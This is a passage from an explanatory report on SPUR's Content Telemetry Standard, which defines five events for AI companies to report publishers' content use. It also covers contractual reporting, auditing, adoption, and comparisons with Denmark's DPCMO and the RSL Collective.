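Payment by answer has weaknesses too. It pays nothing for training, because nobody can count how often an ordinary answer depends on what a model learned from the FT years earlier. In the last row of the table, it also pays the FT almost nothing for 990 articles the AI company took and didn't use. The FT can count crawls from its own server if it recognises the crawler, but it relies on the AI company to count answers. SPUR's standard is an attempt to solve that last problem.

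### The Content Telemetry Standard

SPUR published a draft of its Content Telemetry Standard in June 2026 and version 1.0 on 2 October. Telemetry here means records that an AI company's software sends automatically to the publisher. The standard defines five events and a common format for reporting them. In the table, an AI product has used the FT's merger story in 1,000 answers, and the other figures are also invented:

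| Event | What happened | Number | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The system fetched the story from the FT's site or from a stored copy | 1,000 | The FT sees one fetch from its site. The AI company sees all 1,000 |
| Grounded | The story went into the model's input | 1,000 | The AI company |
| Cited | The answer referred to the story | 400 | The AI company |
| Presented | The user saw the reference or an extract | 300 | The AI company |
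| Engaged | The user clicked, copied or shared | 20 | The AI company, though the FT can see some clicks arrive |

The draft called the fourth event "displayed". Tobitt (2026) reported in *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content* that the last event also covers a user directing an AI agent to act.

Which event the AI company pays for could affect the FT's income as much as the price per event. At 1p an event, the FT would earn £10 for grounding, £4 for citations, £3 for presentation and 20p for engagement. Paying by citation would also give the AI company a reason to cite the FT less. The company could still use the story's facts and link to somebody else's rewrite, or not link at all. Payment for grounding is harder to avoid, since the model can't use an article it hasn't been given, but an article can be in the model's input and contribute nothing to the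 answer.

Version 1.0 covers images, video and audio as well as text, which should make it more useful to Sky News and the BBC than the draft was. The standard doesn't set payments for events. Springer described the data as a starting point for licensing discussions, so the FT and OpenAI would still have to agree on what a grounded answer is worth.

#### How a contract could require reporting

A publisher could use a licence to make an AI company report, which it can't do merely by adopting the standard. Under the *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, a SPUR Coalition draft that accompanies the standard, the publisher puts a reference to SPUR's rules in the licence, together with the events it wants reported and the address where the records should go. If the AI company accepts the licence, reporting becomes one of its conditions.

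To count as "Compliant" under the draft, the company has to send a separate record of each event as it happens, rather than a monthly total. In the hours after a scoop, the FT could then see that thousands of people were getting the story from a chatbot and decide whether to restrict access.

Such detailed records could also reveal what users ask. OpenAttribution, a related project that uses the same names for the events, lists four levels of privacy in its *Glossary*. At the level with the most disclosure, the AI company shares the whole question and answer, and at the level with the least, it shares only which article was involved. SPUR's draft profile lets a licence set a minimum level of disclosure. Its example sets the lowest, which lets publishers count uses but doesn't let editors see what readers wanted to know.

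#### How a publisher could check the numbers

Langer noted, citing the draft, that four of the five events have no independent observer. The company reporting how often it used an article would usually be the one paying for it. If OpenAI reported 600 grounded answers instead of 1,000, the FT would lose £4 in the example and have no obvious way of finding out. A digital signature on each record would prove who sent it, but not that the record was true or that OpenAI had sent every record.

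Buttle accepts this and wants publishers to negotiate a right to audit. He expects other companies to sell data-checking services, as they did for online advertising after widespread fraud. SPUR scheduled the first meeting of a technical committee for 15 October, to work on auditing and evidence.

Publishers could do some checks themselves. An FT employee could ask a chatbot 50 questions about the merger and see whether the FT received a record for every answer that cited it. This works only if each answer has its own record, which is a good reason for SPUR to insist on separate records. The check would miss an answer that used the FT's story without showing any sign of it.

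#### Who has adopted it

None of the large AI developers is known to have adopted the standard by early December 2026. In October SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board of about 20 members. None had confirmed when Digiday reported on the invitations. Google said it "frequently" engages with SPUR, and the other four didn't reply. Springer said OpenAI knew about the standard but had not commented on it.

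Microsoft has shown the most interest. It attended a London workshop on the draft standard, as did Fastly, which sells protection against bots. TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, three smaller companies that connect publishers with AI developers, have told SPUR they plan to build the standard into their products. That would give publishers some experience with it, but these companies can't see what happens inside ChatGPT.

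Seven publisher groups have also asked the EU and Canada to use their summit in Montreal on 29 and 30 October to commit to monitoring AI companies' use of news (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). The groups backed SPUR's standard as well. A promise to monitor would still be much weaker than a law requiring AI companies to report that use.

### Denmark and the RSL Collective

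Danish publishers went much further than SPUR. In 2021 almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, formed the Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) to negotiate with technology companies on their behalf. The RSL Collective, which started in September 2025, aims to do something similar worldwide. RSL (Really Simple Licensing) is also a format that websites can use to state their terms for AI companies, and publishers can use it without joining the collective.

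| | SPUR | DPCMO | RSL Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates | Each publisher | DPCMO for its members | The collective for publishers that opt in |
| What it offers AI companies | A reporting standard | Licences to Danish journalism | One licence to all members' content at one price |
| Separate deals | Allowed | No Danish publisher has one with OpenAI | Publishers can opt out of particular licences |
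| Results the Reuters Institute reported | Draft standards in progress | Interim deals with search engines and a deal with ProRata | Licence not yet active |

DPCMO's interim deals cover the extracts that Google, Bing and three smaller search engines show in their results. The final price still depends on a dispute with Google over what the journalism is worth. OpenAI has not signed, and DPCMO is suing it. The Danish publishers DPCMO represents have stayed united for five years but earn nothing from OpenAI, while the FT has been earning money from it since 2024 and the Guardian since 2025.

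This comparison gives some support to McCabe's view of collective licensing, but it isn't a fair test, because most of OpenAI's users would hardly miss Danish news, while British and American news would be much harder to replace. DPCMO's unity does prevent OpenAI from signing one Danish newspaper and using that deal to put pressure on the rest, as Google reportedly can in Britain, though this benefit hasn't appeared in DPCMO's income so far.

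The RSL Collective would save AI companies from negotiating with thousands of publishers, but they can already get most of the articles for free. According to the Reuters Institute, the collective has about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian. The Guardian's membership seems to conflict with McCabe's remark that collective licensing minimises the outcome. But Tobitt said the same number of organisations had endorsed RSL's technology, so the Guardian may support the format without intending to sell its journalism through the collective.

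The Guardian could sensibly use both direct and collective licences. It could negotiate directly with Google and OpenAI, and let a collective license its work to hundreds of small developers whose payments wouldn't cover the legal fees for separate deals. SPUR's standard is designed to work with RSL, whose machine-readable terms could include the demand for usage data.

### Whether AI companies will share the data

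WAN-IFRA's *We don't want to sleepwalk into this* (2026) describes Chinnappa's own "NATO for News", which he proposed in March 2026 and which is based on publishers working together within each country. He told Ponsford that SPUR had good potential, but he doubted it could persuade AI companies to share usage data. His alternative is the shared API, which would give publishers their own records of what each company fetched.

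Chinnappa is right that publishers shouldn't have to depend on the buyer's records. But his API, like payment by crawl, wouldn't show them how often an AI company used an article. If the company fetched the merger story once and stored a copy, the publishers would see one request, however many answers drew on it. They would need a contract that banned storage and a way to check that the company obeyed it. The API would also work only if the publishers could stop scrapers from getting the articles elsewhere.

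Buttle thinks AI companies will eventually have to report because publishers will withhold their most valuable work from those that don't. Withholding could work for a licensed feed of premium articles, but it is less likely to work while AI companies can buy scraped copies. Sweeting compared SPUR's plan with Hollywood's control of DVDs. The studios encrypted their films, so manufacturers needed the studios' licence to make players that could show them. News publishers have no equivalent control over an article that thousands of people can open in a browser.

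Sweeting suggested that fear of lawsuits could give AI companies the incentive they lack. Buttle agrees, and told Langer that an American ruling against unlicensed grounding would be "likely to force a licensing market into existence". That is plausible, because a company paying for each use would need to count uses anyway. If so, SPUR's success may depend more on cases such as the Guardian's against Cohere than on the quality of its standard. If the courts decide that grounding is fair use, AI companies will have much less reason to send publishers the data.

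### Founders with their own deals

Ponsford criticises publishers that publicly call for unity while signing confidential contracts, and the same criticism could be made of SPUR's founders. The Guardian and the FT already had contracts on undisclosed terms with both OpenAI and Google when they signed the letter.

Someone in the audience in Marseille put a similar point to McCabe. He replied that the founders "can get deals, but they want to create SPUR", and that they had done so for the future of journalism. The FT and the Guardian already had contracts, so they weren't acting out of frustration at having none. But self-interest could also explain the founders' decision, because a publisher with a contract will soon have to negotiate a renewal and so has more immediate use for usage data than one without.

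Louis Dreyfus, the chief executive of Le Monde, raised the opposite objection at the same congress. His newspaper has contracts with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta and expected to sign more in 2026. He asked how SPUR could help a publisher that already deals with the platforms directly, and said collective action can make a company "less agile, less powerful".

Buttle replied that Le Monde should take the money, but that its OpenAI contract was mainly a way for OpenAI to avoid a lawsuit. He said OpenAI would use Le Monde's articles with or without a contract, so the deal gave Dreyfus only "the illusion of control". If he is right, the same may well be true of the contract he helped the FT negotiate. His argument also supports enforceable contract terms better than it supports a voluntary standard.

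Dreyfus could also wait and use SPUR's standard without paying for membership, because SPUR has published it openly. Le Monde would then benefit from other publishers' work, much as an AI developer benefits when a rival pays for journalism. SPUR needs enough members to fund the work and persuade AI companies to support the standard, but it doesn't need any particular publisher to join.

Separate deals would help SPUR if its members used them to demand reporting from AI companies. The FT could ask OpenAI for records in SPUR's format when their contract comes up for renewal. If OpenAI agreed, it would be the first large AI company to use the standard. SPUR doesn't require members to ask for this, and neither the FT nor the Guardian has said it will.
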